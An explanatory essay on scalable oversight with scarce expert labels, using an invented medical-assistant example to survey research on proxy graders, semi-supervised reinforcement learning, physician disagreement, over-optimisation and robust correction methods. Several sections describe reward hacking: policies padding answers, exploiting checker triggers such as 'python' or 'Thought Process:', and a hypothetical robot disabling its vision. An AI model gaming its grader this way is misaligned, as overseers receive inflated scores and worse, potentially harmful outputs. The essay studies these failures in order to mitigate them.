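# Scalable oversight when expert feedback is scarce: combining infrequent accurate labels with cheap approximate oversight

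## When expert judgement is rare and cheap judgement is frequent

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work people cannot check in full. Sometimes no human can judge the work. More often, at present, a competent person could judge any single output given time, but the system produces far more outputs than competent people have time to check. The subject here is this shortage of expert time, which arises wherever training needs a doctor, a lawyer or a senior engineer to decide whether an answer was good. A sizeable industry has grown up around it. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency physician who grades medical answers through Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with tens of thousands of such experts, some of whom earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

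### The parts of a training run

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a judge scores it with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing an output or action in each situation. An episode is one complete attempt, which can be thousands of actions in a video game or a single reply from a chatbot.

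For mathematics or code, a program can often supply the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running tests. No such program exists for medical advice, so developers train a reward model, which learns from past human judgements to predict the score a person would give, or they instruct a general-purpose language model to grade the answers. Either can serve as the automated grader, the model that scores the policy's outputs during training. The grader's instructions are often a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

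Suppose a woman on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI medical assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The assistant tells her to avoid ibuprofen because the combination can cause bleeding, and suggests aspirin instead. A grader whose rubric includes the item "warns against combining ibuprofen and warfarin" awards the points. A physician would mark the answer down because aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding.

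The physician's verdict is an expert label, which is accurate but expensive and applies to one output. The grader's mark is a cheap label. Training maximises the proxy reward, a score built from cheap labels. The proxy reward stands in for the true objective, which is what a careful expert would conclude after enough time with the answer.

Suppose one training run scores 100,000 answers and a physician needs six minutes to review each. Full review would take 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person. The developer can pay for 300 hours, enough for expert labels on 3,000 answers, or 3% of the total. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of AI triage advice, paid US physicians $200 an hour and physicians elsewhere $125. At the US rate, full review would cost $2 million and the 300 hours would cost $60,000.

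These figures are invented but plausible. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) needed on the order of 100,000 scored samples to train small models entirely on the judgements of a stand-in expert (a much stronger model). Six minutes is fairly quick compared with the times medical projects report. Physician trainees working on *MedPAIR* (2025) averaged 3.28 minutes per exam-style question. Clinicians writing marking criteria for *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) took a median of 18 minutes per case. Physicians working on *ProMedical* (2026) spent about 30 minutes comparing two answers against detailed criteria. Oncologists annotating patient notes for *CancerGUIDE* (2025) averaged 46.5 minutes per note, which cost nearly $390 at their rate of $500 an hour.

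| Expert task | Minutes per item | What 300 hours would buy | Share of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style question (*MedPAIR*) | 3.28 | about 5,500 questions | 5.5% |
| Invented medical assistant | 6 | 3,000 answers | 3% |
| Marking criteria for one case (*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*) | 18 | 1,000 cases | 1% |
| Pair of answers compared in detail (*ProMedical*) | 30 | 600 pairs (1,200 answers) | 1.2% |
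| Long oncology note (*CancerGUIDE*) | 46.5 | about 390 notes | 0.4% |

The tasks differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but a developer whose assistant works from full patient records rather than short questions should probably expect to check well under 1% of a run of this size.

Automated graders can judge far more responses than experts can. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the health benchmark HealthBench, the main grader made about 7,300 judgements an hour on one graphics processor, and each response needed about 18 judgements. At that rate, grading 100,000 responses would take roughly 250 hours on one processor, or about a day on ten. The same project budgeted about 80 physician-hours to create and review 80 cases.

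Expert judgement can also be missing from the choice of which grader to trust. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a study of training against rubrics, compared five candidate graders on 40 medical answers and ranked them by how well they correlated with the majority verdict of three frontier language models. This is a sensible way to find the cheap model most like the expensive ones, but it cannot reveal an error that all three expensive models share.

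### The 2016 formulation

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard statement of the problem. It classifies possible accidents by where the design went wrong, and places scalable oversight among the cases where designers know the right objective, or can at least consult someone who does, but lack the resources to evaluate it often.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an office. The designer wants the user to be happy with the result after spending a few hours inspecting it in detail. Nobody can spend hours on every training episode, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether the user seems pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. The robot should also throw away a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray phone. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost anything,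 but it can only ask occasionally. Because the quicker checks track the real objective imperfectly, they can lead to side effects (harm the proxy reward omits) and reward hacking (gaining proxy reward in ways the true objective would not credit). Amodei and colleagues suggested combining "limited calls to the true objective function with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy". For the medical assistant, the limited calls are the 3,000 physician labels and the frequent calls are the 100,000 grader scores.

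"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes studying this with a framework called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. A footnote acknowledges that much of the framework comes from an earlier informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning only in that the learner sees its reward on a small fraction of episodes, or of steps within episodes, while the experimenter still evaluates it on the reward from all of them. In the random version, chance decides which rewards the learner sees. A developer using this version would draw 3,000 of the 100,000 medical answers at random and send those to the physicians. In the active version, the learner requests the rewards that would teach it most and tries to make few requests.

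The obvious baseline is to discard every unlabelled episode and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, which works but is slow. If the algorithm updates the policy after every 500 scored answers, 100,000 labels allow 200 updates and 3,000 labels allow six. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning succeeds if it uses the unlabelled episodes to make the policy learn almost as quickly and robustly as it would with every reward visible.

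Amodei and colleagues listed several approaches to try. One is to train a model to predict the reward and use it to fill in the missing scores, giving predictions less weight than real observations. Active learning can reduce the feedback needed to train this model, for example by requesting the reward at events that look important. The other proposals use unlabelled episodes to learn how the environment responds to actions. These make sense for a robot, which can learn a lot about doors and floors without any reward. A medical assistant that gives one reply per episode has almost no environment to learn about, so it would have to rely almost entirely on predicting the reward.

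A good predictor has to learn both a cheap signal and the conditions under which it holds. The robot might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" closely approximates a detailed evaluation, and later that checking for visible dirt can roughly substitute for asking the question. Each substitute is cheaper than the last but has more exceptions. In the warfarin case, a warning about ibuprofen predicts the physician's approval only if the rest of the answer is sound.

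The 2016 paper also argues that a reliable but sparse true reward may favour openness, because the agent gains from having good approximate evidence about how it will eventually score. Hiding a mess destroys that evidence, since the user's pleased reaction no longer predicts the true reward. The argument works if the true reward remains the target and the approximate signals serve as evidence about it. But if a run directly maximises the score from an approximate grader, hiding the mess can raise the agent's reward. Many present-day runs work this way, so adding a small number of expert labels does not automatically bring the benefit.

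The paper suggested starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes, and then moving on to Atari games. A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot locomotion with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. That is a smaller share than the 3% in the medical example, but the problem is still not largely solved, because those labels came from non-experts choosing between two segments of behaviour. Almost anyone can see which simulated robot is moving better, whereas a medical label can take six minutes or forty-six from someone with years of training.

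Labels missing at random are the easier case. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalised a harder one, in which the reward function is available in some settings but missing in others where the policy must also succeed. A developer whose expert panel has cardiologists but no paediatricians would be in this position. Three thousand labels on heart disease may be little evidence of how well the grader marks advice on feverish infants, and adding more cardiology labels may not help.

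### Impossible to judge, or too expensive

After 2016, much of the work on scalable oversight turned to systems more capable than their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that potentially outperform people on most of the relevant skills. They advocated an experimental design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without specialist help, and specialists judge the result only at the end of each cycle. For example, a group of non-clinicians might try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.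 The developer of the invented assistant has an easier problem because she can bring in physicians during training, though only for 300 hours.

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argued that discussion had neglected the more central use of these techniques. In his account, AI systems will take many actions that humans could each understand if they investigated for long enough, but the time needed is prohibitive. Oversight techniques should therefore be measured by how much quality they deliver for a given amount of human time. A technique can be valuable because it reduces the time needed for a good judgement, even if it doesn't let anyone judge something they previously couldn't.

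On this view, the quantity that matters is the oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a flaw a reviewer can catch. Spread evenly over 100,000 answers, 300 physician-hours come to just under 11 seconds each, enough to notice an absurd answer but hardly enough to notice the aspirin. Concentrating the hours on 3,000 answers restores the six minutes for each but leaves the other 97,000 without physician review, even though a physician could judge any one of them.

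Shlegeris concedes that "too expensive" and "impossible" amount to the same thing when an action is so subtle that checking it would consume more than the whole project's budget. He thinks the distinction still matters in practice because he expects much of the risk from AI to come from early transformative models that are not far beyond humans in intelligence. It seems implausible to him that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected if a project spent everything on checking it, but very plausible that it would go undetected on the budget people actually set per action. Someone who expects capabilities to move quickly past expert judgement has less reason to accept this emphasis. The case for it is much stronger for ordinary medical answers, which physicians demonstrably can assess. Ye and Benton adopt the same framing for tasks where only a few people can judge well or where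 each judgement takes too long.

He also suggested that if larger models learn more from each label, the best way to train them might use far fewer labels than today, each far more expensive. That could change how the 300 hours should be spent. He thought people often neglected this possibility, and asked for careful research on how the trade-off between the number and quality of labels changes with model size.

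### Too few labels, or labels that come too late

A labelling budget can also fail because labels arrive too late. Shlegeris distinguishes throughput, the number of labels of a given quality the budget can buy, from latency, the delay before each label arrives. More money may increase throughput without reducing latency, since busy clinicians answer when they can.

Expert labels can take weeks to arrive. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, twenty clinicians worked a total of 919 hours over five months, or a little over nine hours a month each. At the same pace, a panel of that size would need about seven weeks to deliver 300 hours. A grader could mark all 100,000 answers within days, and the training run might be over before most of the expert labels came back.

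Late labels lose value because the policy keeps changing. In another early essay, *Efficient feedback*, Christiano contrasted this with image classification, where one set of labelled pictures can train any number of models. Ratings of a model's own answers are specific to that model, and as training changes the model, it produces different answers that need new ratings. Researchers call outputs from the current version of the policy on-policy samples. By the seventh week, the physicians may be explaining what was wrong with aspirin advice that the policy stopped giving in the first week, while nobody has yet reviewed its current advice.

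Christiano's main suggestion was to train an evaluator to predict the human ratings, in parallel with the model it evaluates. He noted that answers could be given absolute scores or compared with one another. Comparisons can keep working as the answers improve, while an absolute scale needs continual adjustment to stay demanding. Either way, the evaluator reduces the number of human ratings needed, but fresh ones are still necessary.

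Delay causes a different problem when an expert reviews an agent's actions before they take effect. The agent may have to wait for permission to continue, so a slow reviewer makes the agent much less useful. The medical assistant avoids this problem during training because no patient acts on its practice answers.

### Expert labels contain errors too

The true objective is what a careful expert would conclude with enough time. The physician's six-minute label is the best available estimate of that conclusion, so treating the label as the objective itself is convenient but slightly wrong.

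*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides the best evidence on the size of the gap. It analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether a model's answer met one written criterion. Typically two physicians judged the same case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, while the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was particular to the case or unexplained. Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a developer would gain little by screening out unusual raters.

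Information helps somewhat more. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when there was no uncertainty. Surprisingly, genuine medical ambiguity had no such effect. A developer could give physicians fuller cases, though Borgohain and Mariathas caution that missing information accounts for only about 3% of the total variance.

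Some of the scatter comes from inconsistency within a single judge. When Ye and Benton had their stand-in expert grade the same story repeatedly, the standard deviation of its scores was 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging four independent gradings would halve that. If the medical developer had four physicians grade each answer, however, it could check only 750 answers instead of 3,000, and averaging would not correct a mistaken belief that all four share.

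Agreement is sometimes much better. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, three physicians rated answers and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.852, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One likely reason is that the answers came from models of very unequal quality, with average scores from 2.64 to 4.77, and large differences are easy to agree on. Borgohain and Mariathas similarly found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because the same votes determined both quality and disagreement, but a weaker effect remained after they corrected for this. Training tends to need the harder comparisons, because several answers from one policy to one question usually resemble each other more than answers from different models do, and the physician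 may have to choose between two acceptable answers.

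## How errors in the cheap signal become reward hacks and side effects

Errors in the grader's marks matter more than random variation in the physicians' labels, because training uses the grader's marks 100,000 times. When the grader credits something the expert would reject, the policy learns to produce more of it, which is reward hacking. Side effects arise when the grader's criteria omit a harm the expert would penalise, because training then does nothing to discourage it. The aspirin advice in the warfarin example was a side effect, because the rubric had no item about aspirin.

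Amodei and colleagues illustrated reward hacks and side effects with hypothetical robots. A cleaning robot that earns reward for an office free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none, which is a hack. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, which is a side effect. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains too many breakable things to list. Medical rubrics have the same problem, because an answer can cause harms that nobody thought to include, such as a needless test, a false alarm or a drug interaction.

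Reward hacks and side effects also need different fixes, because a developer can fix a hack by removing credit for something the grader already detects, while fixing a side effect requires adding a penalty for something the rubric may not mention.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose the medical assistant gives four kinds of answer. The true score is the score a careful physician would give, and the cheap score is the one the grader gives. The numbers are invented.

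| Kind of answer | Starting share | True score | Cheap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 45% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Poor | 45% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Padded with impressive but unhelpful detail | 5% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Looks good but orders a needless scan | 5% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The padded answers receive undeserved credit. The scan answers receive the same mark as good ones because the rubric has no item about unnecessary tests.

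A simple way to model training is to multiply each kind's share by exp(*b* × cheap score) and then rescale the shares to add up to 100%. The number *b* measures how strongly training favors high cheap scores, and *b* = 0 gives the starting model.

| *b* | Good | Poor | Padded | Needless scan | Mean cheap score | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
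| 5 | 67% | 5% | 20% | 7% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.3% | 42% | 6% | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 14% | almost 0% | 85% | 1.5% | 0.87 | 0.45 |

At first, using the grader almost eliminates poor answers and raises the true score by a third. The true score peaks at a *b* slightly above 5, after which padded answers replace good ones. By *b* = 20, the cheap score is at its highest, but the physician would prefer the starting model.

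As *b* increases, a kind's share grows while its cheap score is above the current average and shrinks once it is below. The scan answers score 0.7, so their share rises to a little over 7%, when the average reaches 0.7, and then falls as padding replaces them. There is one scan answer for every nine good ones at every value of *b*, because the two kinds have the same cheap score. A developer who counted scans at *b* = 20 would therefore see a large drop, but good answers would have declined in the same proportion. Using the physician's scores instead, with *b* = 5, would reduce scans to under 1% of answers and raise the true average to 0.76.

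A small reward for the harm changes this. If the grader scored scan answers at 0.75, perhaps because ordering a test looks thorough, there would be about three scan answers for every ten good ones at *b* = 20. The side effect would then be a reward hack as well. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on its task.

### The link to training with a drift penalty

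The exponential formula comes from a common way of training language models. The developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This quantity is zero when the new model gives every answer with the same probability as the old one, and it grows as the two diverge. With a penalty of 1/*b* per unit of divergence, the objective is

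mean cheap score − (1/*b*) × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

This rearranges to a constant minus (1/*b*) times the divergence between the new model and the reweighted one. Divergence cannot be negative, so the reweighted model is the best possible policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same reweighting as an idealised form of this kind of reinforcement learning. A larger penalty corresponds to a smaller *b*. In the example, the reweighted model's divergence from the original model is about 0.46 at *b* = 5, 0.97 at *b* = 10 and 2.21 at *b* = 20.

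Real training only approximates this optimum. The formula also cannot increase the share of an answer that the starting model never gives, because it multiplies a starting share of zero. In practice, a policy can begin giving new answers during training, so the example probably understates what could emerge over a long run.

### Random errors and errors the policy can learn

Suppose the grader also makes random errors, with the same spread for every kind of answer. Some padded answers get high marks by chance, but so do some good and poor ones. On average, the errors multiply the share of each kind of answer by the same factor, which cancels out in the rescaling. The noise makes training less efficient but doesn't favour padding over good advice.

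The same reasoning applies to pass/fail rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an experiment on mathematics problems in which the reward randomly passed 10% of wrong answers and failed 20% of right ones. The gap between the pass rates of right and wrong answers therefore shrank from 100 percentage points to 70. Training algorithms that compare several answers to the same question depend only on this gap, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls *J*. In theory, the policy improves more slowly if *J* is reduced but still positive, learns nothing if *J* is zero, and gets worse if *J* is negative. When the error rates are known, subtracting 0.1 from each reward and dividing by 0.7 restores the correct average. Models trained with this correction performed close to models trained on clean rewards.

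In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on what the answer contains. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check, and deliberately corrupted the checker. Moderate random noise delayed learning but made little difference to the final result. The same was true when the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

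Accepting bad answers did much more damage. In one test, the checker passed any answer close to the right number. By about step 50 nearly every answer passed, so the models had almost no differences to learn from and stopped improving. In another, the checker passed any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and their accuracy levelled off below their potential. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

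The overall error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that the damage tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it gave an answer. A "python" trigger that worked only half the time gave too small an advantage for the models to exploit it. In the four-kind example, likewise, each kind's share initially grows at a rate equal to that share times the gap between its cheap score and the average. Padding begins at only 5%, but its large gap makes it grow almost twice as fast as the scan answers.

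The same failure occurs with graders that no one has deliberately corrupted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve stock openings. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted. False positives are not always this harmful. In one case, software tests that passed some incorrect code inflated a model's training reward by about 8 points, while its accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

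The rule that random noise averages out also has exceptions. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% without noise. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level. In a separate study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3 to 5 points. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that errors in real data are often systematic and ambiguous, so an experiment that flips rewards at random may make training look more robust than it is. A medical grader that consistently gives padded answers higher scores is much more like the "python" checker than like random noise.

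### Over-optimisation curves

The rise and fall of the true score in the four-kind example is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called them "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

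They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With *d* defined as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain later. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxy models had smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to *n* = 60,000, which is fairly strong evidence that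 the curve was not fitted after the fact.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to the proxy failing on answers unlike those in its training data, because independent noise cannot easily explain it. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better because this held among ordinary answers, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. If the proxy score were instead the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the expected gold score. With as much variance in the noise as in the gold score, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy score.

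In the experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

The amount of labelled data also mattered. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and the 300 physician-hours would yield only 600 detailed comparisons. The threshold may well be lower for today's stronger models, but expert comparisons alone may still be too few to train a medical reward model.

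*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve as in reinforcement learning when methods train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting for length, a likely cause, did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If every labelled response were relevant to every question, their theoretical ceiling on the score would rise by only about 24% between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons. The theory also implies that the divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the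 number of comparisons, so a developer with few labels should stop optimizing early.

The pattern of diminishing returns looks solid, and it held when random noise changed a third of the labels. The exact formula is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in the noisy tests of the smallest proxy. The experiments also used no human labels and no policy training, only selection and reweighting of sampled answers. All the gold models measure only the gap between a proxy and its labels, not the gap between the labels and what people really want, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledged for their own.

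### Why a good correlation at the start is not enough

Before training, a developer might reasonably check the grader by having physicians score a sample of answers and calculating how well their scores correlate with the grader's. In the four-kind example, the correlation between the true and cheap scores is 0.84, which most people would consider excellent, yet training with this grader makes the model worse.

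The correlation falls because training changes the answers. It is 0.84 at the start, about 0.07 at *b* = 5, −0.75 at *b* = 10 and −0.91 at *b* = 20. Most of the initial agreement comes from the grader ranking good answers above poor ones. Once the poor answers are gone, the main remaining difference is between good and padded answers, and the grader ranks padded answers above good ones.

In this model, a small increase in *b* changes the mean true score at a rate exactly equal to the covariance between the true and cheap scores in the current mix of answers. Over-optimisation therefore begins when this covariance reaches zero. Measuring the covariance at *b* = 0 shows the developer whether the mean true score will rise or fall at first, but very little about how it will change once *b* is much larger.

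Gupta and Joshi give a real example of a grader deteriorating in this way. As the model producing the answers became stronger, one automated checker went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17%.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, usually the starting model. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r*, for some *r* above zero, on the situations and actions that the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition is stricter than the ordinary sense of the term. At *b* = 10, the assistant already earns credit for padding, but its true score of 0.60 is still above the initial 0.49, so this does not count as reward hacking. The true score falls below 0.49 at about *b* = 17.

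The paper's remedy, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), penalises departure from the reference policy using the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. For the four kinds of answer, this divergence is the sum of each new share squared divided by its old share, minus 1. Padding's rise from 5% to 85% adds over 14 to that sum, while the KL divergence for the whole mix is 2.21. The penalty is therefore especially large when behaviour that was rare at the start becomes common.

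### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on the definition by searching for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all possible true rewards that have correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy. Amodei and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2016, which was to make an agent uncertain about its reward so that it would avoid large changes from a conservative baseline.

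Searching over all possible rewards sounds impossible, but the inner problem has an exact solution. Let *P* be the policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence. In the worst case, the change in true reward is

*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²),

in standard deviations of the true reward. The first term credits the policy for its proxy score, discounted by the correlation. The second charges it for drift that the proxy score does not account for. Training maximises the whole expression. If the true reward really does have correlation *r* with the proxy, and the policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, the actual change cannot be worse than this.

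The formula works well on the four kinds of answer. At *b* = 5 it guarantees a gain of 0.15 in the true score, and the actual gain is 0.16. At *b* = 10 the guaranteed gain falls to 0.06, and the actual gain is 0.11. At *b* = 20 it allows for a loss of 0.17, and the actual loss is 0.03. A developer who used the formula to choose among the three would correctly stop at *b* = 5, and would need physician labels only on the starting model's answers, to estimate *r* and the spread of true scores.

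It does nothing about the existing needless scans, however. For a given average cheap score, the formula favours the smallest departure from the starting shares, so two kinds of answer with the same cheap score keep their original ratio, and there would still be one needless scan for every nine good answers. Robust optimisation can limit the growth of a harm, but removing a harm the starting model already causes requires a signal that identifies it.

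Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management, a grid world where the agent waters tomatoes, and language-model training. The table compares it with ORPO. A score of zero matches the reference policy, and "worst case" means the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation.

| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, robust method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, robust method |
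|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The robust method had the better worst case in all five environments, as expected, since it was trained to maximise that. On the true reward, it scored higher than ORPO in two environments and lower in three. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because its settings were chosen using the true reward, which a developer normally cannot do. Part of the robust method's improvement came from estimating drift more accurately. With equally accurate estimates, ORPO's worst case was better than the robust method's in the tomato environment but still far worse in traffic.

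The pandemic result is the most relevant to side effects because the true reward included a political cost that the proxy omitted. ORPO's policy scored better than the reference policy on the proxy reward but worse on the true reward, while the robust policy scored better on both. A variant of the method that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did better still, with a true reward of 3.7. It also shows which features would hurt the policy most if their weights were wrong, so a developer could see where the proxy needs attention. However, someone must first list suitable features, and Liu and colleagues left the variant out of the glucose tests partly because choosing features would have required medical knowledge.

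Choosing *r* is a serious practical problem. Liu and colleagues trained the robust method at nine values of *r* in each of four environments. In 23 of the 36 cases, the resulting policy had a lower true reward than the reference policy it was supposed to improve on. Selecting *r* by the worst-case score avoided this in all four environments, but the method is not safe at an arbitrary *r*. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating *r* from a sample with true labels and using the lower end of its confidence interval. With 3,000 physician labels and a correlation of 0.84, a standard calculation gives an interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.85, so the medical developer could probably estimate *r* well.

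The guarantee also depends on the reference policy having produced every kind of answer that the new policy gives. Correlation on the starting model's answers places no limit on how bad a new kind of answer could be. In theory the penalty for such answers is infinite, but in practice a neural network has to estimate how unusual each action is, and Liu and colleagues found that the network could miss rare events. Their language-model test also used another model instead of people as the source of truth. The method fixes the proxy, the reference policy and *r* before training begins, so it cannot use expert labels that arrive during the run to correct the grader.

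## Measuring and correcting cheap labels with a small expert sample

A developer who doubts the grader can have physicians mark a random sample of the answers it graded, then adjust the grader's overall average by the average difference between the two sets of marks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluation pipelines skip this step and either treat the grader's marks as the truth or try to improve them by combining several prompts or repeated runs.

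More grading by an automated judge cannot replace the physicians. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the judge's own comparisons cannot separate the quality of an answer from the judge's bias towards a presentation style. If longer answers keep winning, they may be better, or the judge may favour length. A developer can test for this bias with a few trusted labels. Across fifteen real judges, the bias towards long answers was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones, so she has to run the test on the grader she uses.

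### Correcting an average

Suppose the medical grader now passes or fails each of the 100,000 answers, and passes 80% of them. The developer draws 400 answers at random and sends them to physicians, which takes 40 of her 300 hours.

| | Physician passes | Physician fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 250 | 70 |
| Grader fails | 10 | 70 |

The 70 false passes are 17.5% of the sample and the 10 false failures are 2.5%. On average, therefore, the physician's mark is 15 percentage points below the grader's, and the corrected pass rate is 80% − 15% = 65%. In general,

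corrected average = mean cheap label on all outputs + mean of (expert label − cheap label) on the checked outputs.

This is the difference estimator. It is unbiased however bad the grader is, because the average gap between expert and grader in a random sample is, on average, equal to the average gap across all the answers. Adding the sample's average gap to the grader's average therefore cancels the grader's error on average.

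The physicians' own pass rate in this sample is also 65%, so using the grader didn't change the estimate here. The grader helps when a sample is unusually easy or hard. Suppose the developer had instead drawn 400 answers of which the grader passed 84% and the physicians 68%. Comparing the grader's marks on this sample with its marks on the other answers would show that the sample was easier than average. The correction would be −16 points and the estimate 64%, which is closer to the truth than 68%.

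The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(variance of (physician's mark − grader's mark)/*n* + variance of grader's marks/*N*), where physicians check *n* of the *N* answers. The physician's mark minus the grader's is −1 for 17.5% of answers, +1 for 2.5% and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.20 − 0.15² = 0.1775, which gives a margin of about 4.1 points. The physicians' marks alone have a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, which gives a margin of about 4.7 points. To match the corrected estimate without the grader, the developer would need about 513 physician labels instead of 400, so the grader's 100,000 marks save her only about a fifth of the labels, or 11 hours.

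The saving is small because this grader fails only half of the answers a physician would fail, though it passes 96% of those a physician would pass. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected estimate in terms of these two rates, so a developer can use rough guesses of both to predict the saving before paying for any labels.

Survey statisticians have long used the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalised it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and to predictions from any machine-learning model. Its confidence intervals need no assumption about how the model works, but the checked and unchecked outputs must come from the same distribution, and the model must not have learned from the labels used to correct it. A grader that had memorised the 400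 physician marks would match all of them, so the measured correction would be zero even if the grader made errors on the unchecked outputs.

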